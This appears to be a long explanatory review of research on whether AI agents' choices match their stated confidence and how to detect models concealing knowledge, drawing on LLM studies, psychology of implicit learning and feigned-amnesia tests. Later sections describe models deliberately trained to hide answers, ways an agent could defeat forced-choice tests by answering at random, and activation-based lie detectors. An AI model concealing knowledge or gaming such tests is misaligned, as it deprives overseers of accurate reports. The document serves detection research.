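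Each model tended to bet on the same side under both goals, with a correlation of about 90 percent. A hidden belief could produce this pattern, but so could a habit of betting on No. Comparing the bets with actual outcomes might have distinguished the two explanations, but Pal and colleagues compared them only with the models' own probabilities.

Some models' estimates may also have changed, because the betting prompt called for fresh ones. Moving towards the market price would not have made a model switch sides. A model that moves from 70 percent to 55 because the price is 45 should still bet on Yes. But reasoning about the question again could make it switch, even if its estimate changes only slightly. At the same price, a model whose estimate falls from 48 percent to 44 should switch from Yes to No.

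The search test resembles the migration agent's choice between planning and checking. Pal and colleagues measured the models' confidence in their answers to 400 trivia questions. In a separate session, they asked the same questions and let the models use a search tool, described as reliably correct, if they were unsure. They set no confidence threshold for searching, since models may reasonably differ over what counts as unsure. Instead, they sorted the questions into ten bands by confidence and checked whether each model searched less as its confidence rose. A model scored +1 if its searching fell with every step up in confidence, −1 if it rose with every step, and 0 if the two were unrelated.

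Most scores were positive but well below 1. Mistral Small's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities were almost unrelated to when each model searched. Models frequently answered without searching even when their measured confidence was close to zero. Many of these models used the search tool poorly, so an engineer who saw an agent answer without searching could be wrong to conclude that it knew the answer.

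In the last test, a simulated user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should stand by its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. Pal and colleagues used the same scale from −1 to +1 and averaged the scores over four sets of questions. For the three open models, they measured confidence both from token probabilities and by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the model repeated its answer:

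| Model | Score using token probabilities | Score using repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. On one set of factual questions, Llama's defense of the same answers looked almost perfectly irrational when scored by its token probabilities (−0.89) but fairly sensible when scored by its repeated answers (+0.64).

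Good calibration did not guarantee consistency. Across all the tests, the rank correlation between a model's calibration and how consistently it acted averaged 0.17, while the correlation between accuracy and consistency averaged 0.51. These figures are rough, because with seven models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. Stronger models were not always more consistent, however. In the challenge test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44, about the same as Mistral Small and well below GPT-4o mini's 0.88.

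Pal and colleagues suspect that two explanations are both partly right. The measurements may miss whatever confidence the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence that guides all its choices. Another result suggests that the mismatch depends partly on prompting. When the researchers told the open models to add a percentage to their first answer, the scores based on repeated answers rose by 0.19 on average.

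### Answering whatever the penalty

Some models act confidently out of habit. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered ten models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c expects c − (1 − c)λ points from answering, so it should answer only if

c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

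The threshold is 50 percent with a penalty of 1 point, 91 percent with 10 points, and 99 percent with 100 points.

The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67 percent. When the penalty was 10 points or more, its choices matched its stated confidence only 26 percent of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. All ten would have scored better if a simple program had decided whether to answer by applying the threshold to their stated confidence.

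Most of GPT-5-mini's answers were wrong, and its stated confidence missed its accuracy by an average of 58 percentage points. Its behavior was even more overconfident than its statements. An observer who took its answers as sincere bets would conclude that it was secretly at least 91 percent sure of answers to which it had assigned 67 percent confidence. Comparing the answers with the truth, as the engineer does with her 200 databases, shows that the model was not hiding knowledge.

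### What a report must satisfy to be the agent's belief

Neither of these studies specifies how far an honest agent's choices may depart from its reports. Yamin and colleagues worked out an answer that doesn't require an observer to know what the agent wants. They consider a broad class of nearly rational agents, which tend to choose actions that are better given their beliefs but may choose partly at random or lean towards a default habit. If such an agent believes its own reports, its behaviour must meet two conditions.

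One condition is that the report is sufficient, meaning that an observer who knows the report can learn nothing more about the truth from the agent's actions. The facts of a case affect the agent's choices only through its belief. If two patients look equally likely to the agent to be ill, any difference in how it treats them is due to chance and unrelated to which of them is really ill.

The other condition is that choices move with the report. As the reported probability of illness rises, the agent should shift towards actions that are more useful when the patient is ill. To make this precise, let d be the value of an action if the patient is ill minus its value if the patient is healthy. Suppose the values are as follows:

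| Action | Value if ill | Value if healthy | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the illness | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Defer the decision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Declare the patient healthy | −3 | 1 | −4 |

When an agent reports a 30 percent chance of disease, it might diagnose 10 percent of the patients, defer on 30 percent and declare 60 percent healthy, which gives its choices an average d of −2.2. When it reports a 50 percent chance, it might diagnose 30 percent, defer on 50 percent and declare 20 percent healthy, which gives an average of −0.2. The average rises with the reported chance, as the condition requires.

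The proof compares the agent's choices at two beliefs, p and a higher one, p′. At p, the agent does at least as well with the mixture of actions it chose there as it would with the mixture it chose at p′. At p′, the reverse is true. Adding these two inequalities cancels everything except

(p′ − p) × (D′ − D) ≥ 0,

where D and D′ are the average values of d at the two beliefs. Since p′ is higher than p, D′ can't be lower than D.

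An observer usually doesn't know how the agent values each outcome, so Yamin and colleagues search for any set of values that would make the average rise with the report. The agent fails only if no such set exists.

They also proved that observers can't find any further conditions of this kind. If an agent's reports and actions meet both conditions, one can describe an imaginary agent that fully believes the reports and, for each report, chooses each action as often as the real agent does. Because the choices move with the report, a theorem by the mathematician R. Tyrrell Rockafellar guarantees that some set of values makes those choices nearly rational. Because the actions add no information about the truth beyond what the reports give, the imaginary agent would also be right and wrong in the same pattern as the real one. Any test that uses only the reports, the actions and the truth must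 therefore give the same result for both agents. To tell them apart, an observer needs more, such as knowledge of the agent's values or access to its internal state.

Passing is therefore weak evidence of honesty. Yamin and colleagues say that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deceive an observer and still pass. Even an agent that just halves every probability before reporting it can pass, because each report still corresponds to exactly one belief. Its actions therefore add no information beyond its reports, and its choices still move with them. An observer who doesn't know the agent's values can't tell it from an agent that believes the lower numbers and is unusually quick to act. Comparing the reports with the truth would show that they are too low, but not whether the agent believes them.

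### Results on medical diagnoses

Yamin and colleagues applied both conditions to four diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning settings. For each task they drew 200 cases and repeated the questions five times. They asked for the probability of illness in one session and for a decision in another, where the model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer.

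All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency condition, because the decision contained information about the patient that the reported probability did not. Recalibrating the reports to match the actual frequency of illness did not fix this, just as it could not fix the reports of an agent that said 60 percent about every database.

To measure the size of the gap, Yamin and colleagues trained one statistical model to predict illness from the report alone and another to predict it from the report and the decision. Averaged over the four tasks, adding the decision reduced the squared prediction error by these amounts:

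| Model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

A 5 percent reduction would lower an error of 0.20 to 0.19. The improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations, including all four for heart disease. For diabetes, the decisions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 hardly improved the predictions, while Llama's decisions reduced the error by more than a quarter.

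The models did better at meeting the condition that their choices move with the risk they report. In 9 of the 16 combinations, choices clearly shifted in the right direction as the reported risk rose. In six others, the data were consistent with choices that stayed level in places but never moved the wrong way. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition.

A model can fail the sufficiency condition even if it never knows more in a session than it says. Suppose half of the patients have an 80 percent risk of illness and half have a 20 percent risk. The model judges each patient's risk group independently in two sessions, and each judgement has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. In one session it sincerely reports the risk as 80 or 20 percent, and in the other it diagnoses the illness if it judges the risk to be 80 percent. Among the patients reported at 80 percent, about 79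 percent of those it diagnoses are ill, compared with 50 percent of those it doesn't diagnose. Its decisions add a lot of information because they reflect a second, independent judgement of the same patient.

The real models' reports were noisy enough for this to matter. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question about the same patient, the reported probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The theorem applies to an agent with one belief per case, but a language model may form a new belief each time it considers the case. The 16 failures show that a single report omits some of what a model's decisions reveal, but not that the model concealed it.

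### One number behind sixteen answers

If a single report is noisy, combining many answers might give a better estimate of a model's belief. Smolin and Wilder did this with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model gave 16 answers per case, three judgements of probability and 13 decisions, from which Smolin and Wilder inferred one hidden number per case that predicted what the model would do. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible link between the number and the answers, hardly improved the predictions.

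They then measured how much of this predictive power a single stated probability has on its own. For the best models, it had more than 90 percent, measured as the improvement over guessing. For example, if all the other answers together let an observer rank 90 percent of pairs of cases correctly, 40 points better than chance, the stated probability alone would let the observer rank at least 86 percent correctly. For weak models, the stated probability captured much less of the predictive power.

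The decisions also let Smolin and Wilder detect a kind of understatement that can satisfy both of Yamin and colleagues' conditions. They told the models how much each outcome was worth and described the same choice in three ways. A model might be told to screen a patient for kidney disease if the risk was at least 33.3 percent, told that missing a case was twice as bad as an unnecessary test, or offered a bet that won two points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. All three imply the same threshold. A model that halved its probabilities before reporting them, but otherwise followed the instructions, would start to accept the bet when its reported probability reached only about 17 percent.

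GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones, so it showed no sign of such a rule. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent choice described in another way, so someone judging by the bets alone would think these models were less sure than they said. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

Even with known payoffs, an agent could deceive the test by shifting its choices to match its false reports. The models also had no obvious reason to conceal what they thought about kidney disease or survey experiments. All the thresholds were between 5 and 33.3 percent, so we can't tell from the results whether models also hold back when an action requires near certainty, which is where Wang and colleagues' models failed.

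### Changes of credence during reasoning

Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation in a model's repeated reports came from its earlier reasoning. This finding is based on two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and 30 cases per subject area. Each model gave 25 reports on a case, five after each of five pieces of reasoning. If those reports had a standard deviation of 10 points, an even split of the variance would mean a standard deviation of about 7 points between pieces of reasoning and about 7 points among reports that followed the same piece.

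The reasoning influenced the models' decisions too. Smolin and Wilder had the two models write 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and give all 16 answers after each piece. An observer could usually predict a model's decisions better from probabilities it stated after the same piece of reasoning than from those stated after a different piece, sometimes by a wide margin. Probabilities stated after a different piece still helped somewhat, because the model used much of the same knowledge each time.

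The engineer should therefore be wary of comparing a report from one session with a plan from another, since the two may come from different lines of thought. Yamin and colleagues had a good reason to use separate sessions. Stating a belief can influence what a person does next, and a model with its own "60 percent" in context might act cautiously just to match it. Separate sessions prevent this influence, but they also make a genuine change of credence look like a mismatch between the report and the plan.

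She could study the change by making ten copies of the agent's session just after it reports 60 percent. Each copy decides whether to make the 10-minute check and states its confidence again just before acting. Suppose four copies skip the check. If those four report about 90 percent, while the six that check still report about 60, further reasoning raised the four copies' confidence and explains why they skipped it. If the four still report 60 percent, a change in confidence is a less likely explanation, because skipping the check makes sense only above about 83 percent. They may still have skipped it out of habit.

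### Changing a model's confidence from the inside

None of these experiments shows whether confidence causes a model's choices or merely accompanies them. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010.

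Kumaran and colleagues first had a model choose one of four answers. They recorded the probability the model gave to its answer as the next token, and adjusted that probability to match the model's accuracy on other questions. They also showed the model its answer and asked it to describe how likely the answer was to be right by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then repeated the question with a fifth option, declining to answer.

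GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6 percent of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which ones it would decline far better than their difficulty, their topic or how easily a search could find relevant information. It was about equally likely to answer or decline when its adjusted confidence was 77 percent.

To change confidence directly, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma, whose internal activations they could read and alter. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which this preference was weak. The average difference in activations between the two sets gave them a direction, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activations while it answered new questions, a technique called *activation steering*. Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2 percent of the questions. It declined 66.5 percent with the strongest steering towards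 low confidence and 7.0 percent with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

As steering led the model to answer more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. A model can thus act much more confidently without knowing more, which is another reason to score its answers as well as its choices.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift of confidence from declining towards the answers, and about a quarter to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice. The first figure is less informative than it sounds because they measured the shift using the same token probabilities that determine whether the model answers or declines, so the two were bound to be closely linked. They also built the steering direction from cases that differed in how strongly the model leaned towards declining, so steering may have changed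 a general tendency to decline as well as confidence in the answer. The experiment shows that something inside the model closely related to confidence controls this choice, but it doesn't fully separate confidence from willingness to answer.

In a final test, the models were told to decline whenever their confidence was below a given percentage. They declined more often as the percentage rose, so they could follow such a rule, though not exactly. At an instructed threshold of 46 percent, GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer when its adjusted confidence was 80 percent, even though the rule called for an answer. It acted as if it were much less sure than its token probabilities suggested, whereas an engineer looking for concealed knowledge would expect it to act more sure.

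### Two partial readings of one state

Kumaran and colleagues also found that a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities measure somewhat different things. The correlation between them was only about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, each helped to predict whether the model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the other. This was true of stated confidence even though it was worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

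Gemma's activations suggest why. From the activations just before the model answered, a simple statistical predictor could recover 39 percent of the variation in stated confidence and 58 percent of the variation in token probabilities. Most of the information it recovered about either measure was absent from the other. Adding either measure to the activations barely improved the prediction of the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures only partly reflect a richer internal state.

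A model could therefore say 60 percent, have a token probability of 80 percent and choose in a way that fits neither number exactly, without trying to mislead anyone. An observer who treats the token probability as the model's true belief and the stated figure as a false report is favoring one incomplete measure over another. In this experiment, the stated figure helped predict what the model would do.

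The richer state did not seem to contain hidden knowledge of the right answers. Gemma's activations predicted whether its answer was correct only slightly better than chance. After Kumaran and colleagues accounted for the two measures of confidence, the remaining information about correctness in the activations did not help predict when the model would decline. These results cover one model that answered multiple-choice questions without writing out its reasoning. They also provide little evidence about a model trained to conceal what it knows, for which researchers need probes aimed at the concealed knowledge.

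### Why the betting results look so much worse

Pal and colleagues found models betting against their own probabilities, while Smolin and Wilder found that a single stated probability predicts most of what the best models do. Improvements in models probably explain part of the difference. Pal and colleagues' strongest models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas Smolin and Wilder tested models as recent as GPT-5.6. Smolin and Wilder also found that consistency generally rose with capability, and their weaker models behaved much less coherently.

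The two studies also defined consistency differently. Pal and colleagues required a model to bet on Yes when its probability for an event was above the market price and on No when it was below. Smolin and Wilder's main test only required a model's choices to rise and fall predictably with its confidence, whatever its threshold. A model might ignore the odds and bet on Yes whenever it thinks an event is more likely than not, and on No otherwise. If it gives an event a 40 percent chance and the market price is 30, it will bet on No, which Pal and colleagues would count as a bet against its own belief. The same model could score very well on Smolin and Wilder's main test, because an observer who has learned its habit can predict its choices from its stated probabilities.

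Prices close to the model's own estimate make the betting test even harsher, because a small random change can then put a bet on the wrong side. Pal and colleagues' token probabilities were also a poor measure. Across their tests, these probabilities differed from the models' accuracy by an average of 43 points, compared with 13 for stated probabilities.

The earlier failures still matter, because someone who relies on an agent to place bets or skip checks needs it to use the right threshold, not just a predictable one. Progress can't fully explain the gap, since Wang and colleagues found large failures in models as recent as Gemini 3 Flash. Their models had to work out a threshold from a penalty, whereas Kumaran and colleagues told older models the threshold or urged them to be careful, and those models did decline to answer. The wording may have made the difference, but the two studies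 also used different questions. The four studies and Wang and colleagues' test differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap is due to newer models and how much to the method.

### How ordinary incoherence leads to false accusations

Suppose an engineer concludes that an agent is concealing something whenever its choice doesn't match its report. Of 100 agents, one is concealing something, and its choices never match its reports. The other 99 are honest, but their choices fail to match 21 percent of the time, as did those of the most consistent model in Pal and colleagues' betting test. If the engineer checks one choice per agent, the concealing agent and about 21 honest ones will be accused, so about 95 percent of the accusations will be false.

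Counting mismatches over more cases doesn't solve the problem by itself. Over 200 choices, each honest agent would produce about 42 mismatches, far more than a perfectly coherent agent would. A significance test against perfect coherence would flag nearly all of these honest agents as incoherent. With more data, the engineer could become more certain that an agent is incoherent without learning why.

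She needs to know how often the agent's choices fail to match its stated confidence when it has nothing to hide. She has to measure this on the same kind of choice, because the direction of the mismatch depends on the task. Wang and colleagues' models answered when they should have declined, while GPT-4o declined when it should have answered under Kumaran and colleagues' rule. So she could record how often the agent skips a worthwhile check on 100 databases whose versions it read in open files, and on 100 similar ones whose versions it read in restricted files. If it skips the check for 21 percent of the first group and 24 percent of the second, the ordinary mismatch explains both rates. If the rates are 21 and 60 percent, the difference is about six standard errors, and a general failure to act on its stated confidence can't account for it.

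## Tests of people who say they do not know

Since at least 1884, psychologists have studied a version of the engineer's problem by checking how often people are right when they say they are guessing. Some studies test volunteers who have no reason to lie, and others test defendants and patients who say they have lost a memory but may be pretending.

### Learning a grammar without noticing

Many of the experiments on volunteers use artificial grammars, which Arthur Reber introduced in the 1960s. Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, ran a typical version. Volunteers saw strings of five to nine letters, drawn from M, T, V, R and X, and wrote down what they remembered of each. The strings looked random but followed rules about letter order. The volunteers then learned that there were rules, but not what they were, and judged whether each of 60 new strings obeyed them. Half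 did, so guessing would average 50 percent correct. The three groups averaged between 65 and 71 percent.

People in these experiments usually can't state the rules. In *Subjective measures of unconscious knowledge*, Dienes points out that this is weak evidence that they are unaware of what they have learned, because they may leave out anything they aren't certain of. Researchers therefore ask how confident people are in each answer and then apply two tests, whose assumptions Dienes (2004) examines in *Assumptions of Subjective Measures of Unconscious Mental States*.

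Under the *guessing criterion*, people have unconscious knowledge if they do better than chance on the answers they call guesses. For example, they might be right on 60 percent of the strings they say they guessed. A single volunteer who gets 15 out of 25 guesses right is only one standard deviation above chance, so researchers average over many volunteers.

Under the *zero-correlation criterion*, people have unconscious knowledge if they perform above chance but are no more accurate when they feel confident than when they don't. A volunteer who is right 65 percent of the time whether or not she feels confident has learned something about the grammar but can't tell when she is using it.

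For the engineer's 200 databases, the guessing criterion would test for underconfidence at a single level of stated confidence, and the zero-correlation criterion would test whether stated confidence has no resolution.

A missing correlation is hard to interpret, because inconsistent ratings weaken the correlation and a small study may then fail to detect it. Discover's *Evidence for "Unconscious Learning" Questioned* describes a review of experiments like Shanks's, in which people search for a letter in repeated layouts. In 78.5 percent of the studies, researchers found no significant evidence that people were aware of the repetition. But when the reviewers pooled the data, they found clear evidence of awareness, with an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. A study would need more than 80 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

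### Where people set the bar for a guess

The guessing criterion is misleading if people say "I'm guessing" when they only mean "I'm not very sure". Suppose a volunteer says she is guessing about 100 strings. She has no idea about 80 of them and gets half of those right. She has a hunch about the other 20 and gets 90 percent of those right. She is right about 40 + 18 = 58 strings, so she seems to have unconscious knowledge even though she was aware of every hunch.

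People can also change what they count as a guess. In an experiment by Twyman that Dienes describes, volunteers who were told that they were underconfident said "guess" less often. For one grammar, whose rules were easier to notice, the answers they still called guesses also became less accurate. Similarly, if the volunteer in the example stopped calling 15 of her 20 hunches guesses, she would be right on only 52 percent of the 85 strings she still called guesses. Conversely, if an experimenter made people readier to say "guess", their guesses would be more accurate.

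Dienes offers another explanation for Twyman's result. People who hear that they are underconfident may start looking for signs that an answer is right, such as how quickly it came to mind, and may then infer that they know something they had not been aware of knowing. If an engineer tells an agent that it has been underconfident and its stated confidence then rises, the same two explanations are possible.

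For the other grammar, volunteers also made fewer guesses, but their accuracy on those guesses did not change. They apparently could not tell which guesses were more likely to be right.

Some evidence suggests that guesses draw on a different kind of knowledge from confident answers. Dienes describes an experiment in which generating random numbers during the test made people's confident answers less accurate but did not affect their guesses. Mealor and Dienes (2012), in *No-loss gambling shows the speed of the unconscious*, found the same pattern when they gave people little time to answer. If guesses were only hunches that people were reluctant to admit, distraction and haste should have made them less accurate too. Sceptics reply that people may have less of the same knowledge when they guess. Accuracy of 60 percent also has less room to fall than accuracy of 73 percent.

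### What wagering adds

Bets offer a way to measure confidence without relying on what people mean by "guess". Persaud, McLeod and Cowey had people bet £1 or £2 on each judgement about an artificial grammar. They won the stake if they were right and lost it if they were wrong. A person with a probability p of being right can expect to win

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

pounds for each pound staked. To maximise expected winnings, she should therefore bet £2 whenever p is above 50 percent, so a £1 bet suggests that she thinks she is only guessing. Yet Dienes reports that people were right on 77 percent of the answers on which they bet £1.

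A small bet may also reflect a dislike of losing. If losing a pound feels twice as bad as winning one feels good, and p is the chance of winning, each pound staked is worth p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is positive only when p is above 67 percent. Someone who is 60 percent sure would then bet only £1, even though she is aware that she knows something. This explains the 77 percent result only if people who judged their chances correctly weighed losses more than three times as heavily as gains.

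Dienes and Seth compared three ways of measuring confidence. One group bet one or two sweets on each answer, and another said "guess" or "sure". A third used *no-loss gambling*. After each answer, the volunteer chose one of two face-down cards, one of which was worth a sweet. She then bet on either her answer or the card. She lost nothing if she was wrong. Anyone who thought her answer was even slightly more likely than not to be right should have bet on it.

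| Method | Answers given with low confidence | Extra accuracy when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Bet one or two sweets | 63% | 10.5 points |
| Say "guess" or "sure" | 46% | 15.2 points |
| Bet on the answer or a card | 28% | 17 points |

The share of answers that counted as guesses thus more than doubled from the card method to the one with losses. In the group that could lose sweets, people who were more averse to risk seemed less aware of what they knew, with a correlation of about 0.5. The group that said "guess" or "sure" showed no significant link. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* likewise found that changing the size of the bets can make people look more or less aware.

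Volunteers still failed to notice some of their knowledge when they had nothing to lose. When they bet on the card instead of their own answer, they had still classified 58 percent of the strings correctly. Mealor and Dienes repeated the experiment with a computerised 50:50 gamble in place of the cards. Volunteers classified each string and chose their bet with a single keypress, so a brief sense of knowing could not fade between the two decisions. Their answers were right 73 percent of the time when they bet on them and 60 percent of the time when they chose the gamble, so they gave up about ten sweets for every hundred times they chose the gamble.

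The engineer therefore can't assume that an agent's bets reveal everything it knows. These volunteers' bets fitted a credence of 50 percent, but their answers were right 60 percent of the time. Their knowledge influenced their answers but not their bets. According to Dienes, people in perception experiments also based plans on what they said they had seen, but not on what they said they had guessed.

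An agent that names the right version only when forced to choose may resemble these volunteers. The comparison is less convincing if the agent skips the 10-minute check mostly on the databases it is right about, because its knowledge then also influences its decisions.

The engineer might also ask the agent how it knows the version. An agent that can't explain isn't necessarily hiding a source. Dienes distinguishes knowing that a judgement is right from knowing what it is based on. For example, native speakers can confidently tell that a sentence is ungrammatical but often can't say which rule it breaks.

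### Scoring worse than chance

A defendant who claims to have forgotten a crime, unlike a volunteer in a grammar experiment, may have a reason to hide what they know. In a *forced-choice test*, an examiner asks about details of the crime, such as whether the stolen money was in an envelope or a tin. Each question has two equally plausible answers, only one of them right. Someone who really has no memory of the crime should score at about chance. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, explain that people who are pretending may deliberately avoid the right answers and so score below chance. They can do this consistently only if they know which answers are right.

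With 15 questions, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers for someone who guesses. One has no right answers, 15 have one, 105 have two and 455 have three. The probability of getting three or fewer right is therefore

(1 + 15 + 105 + 455)/32,768 ≈ 0.018.

Someone who knows the answers and deliberately gets 90 percent of them wrong would score three or fewer about 94 percent of the time. Such a person is about 54 times as likely to score that low as someone who remembers nothing. If these were the only two possibilities, a score of three or fewer would raise the probability that the person is pretending from 5 percent to about 74 percent.

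The thesis *Response Strategies of Instructed Malingerers during Forced Choice Testing* recommends a stricter cut-off than the traditional one, which fails up to 5 percent of honest guessers. In the example, a cut-off of two right answers would reduce false accusations from 1.8 to 0.4 percent of honest guessers and still catch 82 percent of such pretenders.

Two studies tried the method on students who committed a mock crime and then pretended to have forgotten it. *Symptom validity testing of feigned dissociative disorder* (2002) gave 20 students 15 questions, and eight of them (40 percent) scored below chance. If the cut-off was three right answers, fewer than one of the 20 would be expected to score that low by guessing.

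*Symptom validity testing of feigned amnesia for a mock crime* (2004) gave 39 students 25 questions about the crime, mixed with 25 bogus questions to discourage them from scoring at chance. On the real questions, 59 percent scored below chance. The longer test may account for part of the increase. A pretender who answers each question correctly 30 percent of the time has a 30 percent chance of scoring three or fewer out of 15, but a 51 percent chance of scoring seven or fewer out of 25. The two cut-offs are about equally strict for honest guessers.

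Many pretenders still escaped detection, so a score near chance is weak evidence of honesty. Some answer at random on purpose, which gives them the same expected score as someone with no memory. In both mock-crime studies, students who understood how the test worked were no more likely than others to score at chance. But Orthey, Vrij and colleagues found in *Resistance to coaching in forced-choice testing* that explaining the test to guilty examinees made it less valid, because the examinees stopped avoiding the right answers.

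Examiners can also compare a person's score with those of patients who have genuine memory problems. In the Test of Memory Malingering, people look at 50 simple drawings and then pick them out from pairs. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* explains that people with real brain disorders do quite well on this test, so a score below 45 on either of two later rounds suggests that the person is pretending. A score of 40 would therefore be suspicious, although it is far above the 25 or so expected by chance.

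### Knowledge without deliberate deception

Getting 12 or more out of 15 questions right by guessing is as unlikely as getting three or fewer right, so either score is strong evidence that the person has information about the answers. Someone who is trying to answer well can score above chance using knowledge she is unaware of, as the grammar volunteers did. A score far below chance suggests that the person recognised the right answers and chose the others.

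Even strong evidence of knowledge may not justify calling someone a malingerer, a person who fakes an illness or disability for gain. *Adapting Symptom Validity Testing to Evaluate Suspicious Complaints of Amnesia* (Frederick, Carter and Powel, 1995) describes three people who claimed to have forgotten something. Two were being assessed for fitness to stand trial, and the third was having a medical examination for an insurer. The examiners concluded from the answers to forced-choice questions that all three remembered what they said they had forgotten, but did not classify all three as malingerers.

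In *Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder*, Huntjens, Peters and colleagues (2006) tested 22 patients who experienced themselves as having separate identities and reported that one identity couldn't remember what another had learned. On a multiple-choice memory test, the patients chose wrong answers more often than chance, as did people instructed to fake the condition, so the patients seemed to be using knowledge of the right answers. But they differed from the fakers in which wrong answers they chose, and Huntjens and colleagues suggest that the patients had false beliefs about their own memory. If so, people can score below chance by using knowledge they sincerely believe they don't have.

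A single low score can also be harder to interpret when the person's other scores are near chance. *Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia* reports a woman who scored 26, 15 and 23 out of 50 in three rounds of the Test of Memory Malingering. The chance of scoring 15 or lower by guessing is about 0.3 percent in a single round, but about 1 percent in at least one of three rounds. A lack of effort could explain the scores of 26 and 23, but it alone would not make a score of 15 more likely than guessing does.

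### Testing an AI agent in the same way

The engineer could adapt the forced-choice test to find out whether an agent is using information it says it doesn't have. She sets up 15 servers and tosses a coin to decide which of two ports each one uses. She records the ports in a restricted file that the agent can open. If the agent says it doesn't know the ports, she asks it to choose one for each server anyway.

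An honest guesser could score below chance on questions about a real crime because a wrong answer may seem more plausible than the right one, and examiners can't fully prevent this. Likewise, an agent might consistently name the wrong database version because it learned from outdated documentation. Assigning the ports by coin toss avoids this problem, since neither general knowledge nor a common misconception can then make an agent that hasn't seen the file score above or below chance on average.

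She can also test a copy of the agent that never had access to the file, a comparison an examiner can't make with a defendant. And she can ask the same question in many fresh sessions without the agent remembering its earlier answers, as a person would. But she still needs to ask about more than one server, because an agent with a fixed but mistaken guess about one server will name the wrong port in all 100 sessions, just like an agent that knows the right port and avoids it.

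A score of three or fewer would be strong evidence that the agent had the information and that having it led the agent to avoid the right answers. The agent's reason would be harder to establish. A defendant who fakes amnesia may hope to avoid a trial, but researchers understand much less about what a language model might be trying to achieve. Training to keep restricted information private could lead the agent to avoid the right ports even if it wasn't trying to hide that it had read the file. The agent might also be wrong about what it knows, as Huntjens and colleagues suggest their patients were.

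She could learn little from a score near seven or eight, because the agent may have learned about forced-choice tests in training and could deliberately choose at random. Adding bets would not help, since language models often bet against their own stated probabilities and may not care about winning. Even good betting would not show that the agent was aware of its knowledge, because, as Dienes and Seth note, simple learning algorithms can learn to bet well without being conscious.

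## Models trained to conceal, and readings of their internal states

The engineer can't measure how well her tests detect concealment, because she doesn't know which of her agents are concealing anything. A wrong answer looks the same whether an agent hid the right one or didn't know it. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing a fact and training a model to hide it, so that they can count a detector's mistakes. Suppose they test a detector on 100 models that hide an answer and 100 that never learned it. If it flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second, its hit rate is 80 percent and its false alarm rate is 10 percent.

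The training generally includes some examples in which the model uses a fact and others in which it denies knowing that fact or answers wrongly. Some researchers also include a cue that makes the model answer correctly, so they can confirm that it still has the answer.

Casademunt and Cywiński (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, point out that dishonesty in models trained to conceal may not resemble dishonesty that arises without such training. They tested lie detectors on censored Chinese models instead. Asking a censored model to judge its own answers worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model to judge them, and required no access to the censored model's internal states.

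### Reading an answer that a model hides

Dingeto (*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, 2026) tried to distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that doesn't know it. The method adapts the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto looked for such a response in a model's activations.

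The method starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, Dingeto recorded the activations at the end of every option and subtracted the average for the wrong options from the activations for the right one. Averaging these differences over many questions gives a direction that separates right options from wrong ones. On a new question, each option is scored by how far its activations lie in that direction. The model seems to recognise the option with the highest score.

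The main test used Gemma 2 9B, trained to answer academic questions correctly when the prompt contained a cue and wrongly otherwise. When the model hid an answer, the right option had the highest score 82 percent of the time. On questions the model didn't know, the figure was 21 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. A method that used only the text of the options found the right one 30 percent of the time.

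An auditor who doesn't know the right answer can't tell whether the highest-scoring option is correct, so Dingeto also measured the gap between the highest score and the score of the model's answer. If "version 14" scores 2.1 and the model answers "version 15", which scores 0.4, the gap is 1.7. A large gap suggests that the model recognised one answer and gave another.

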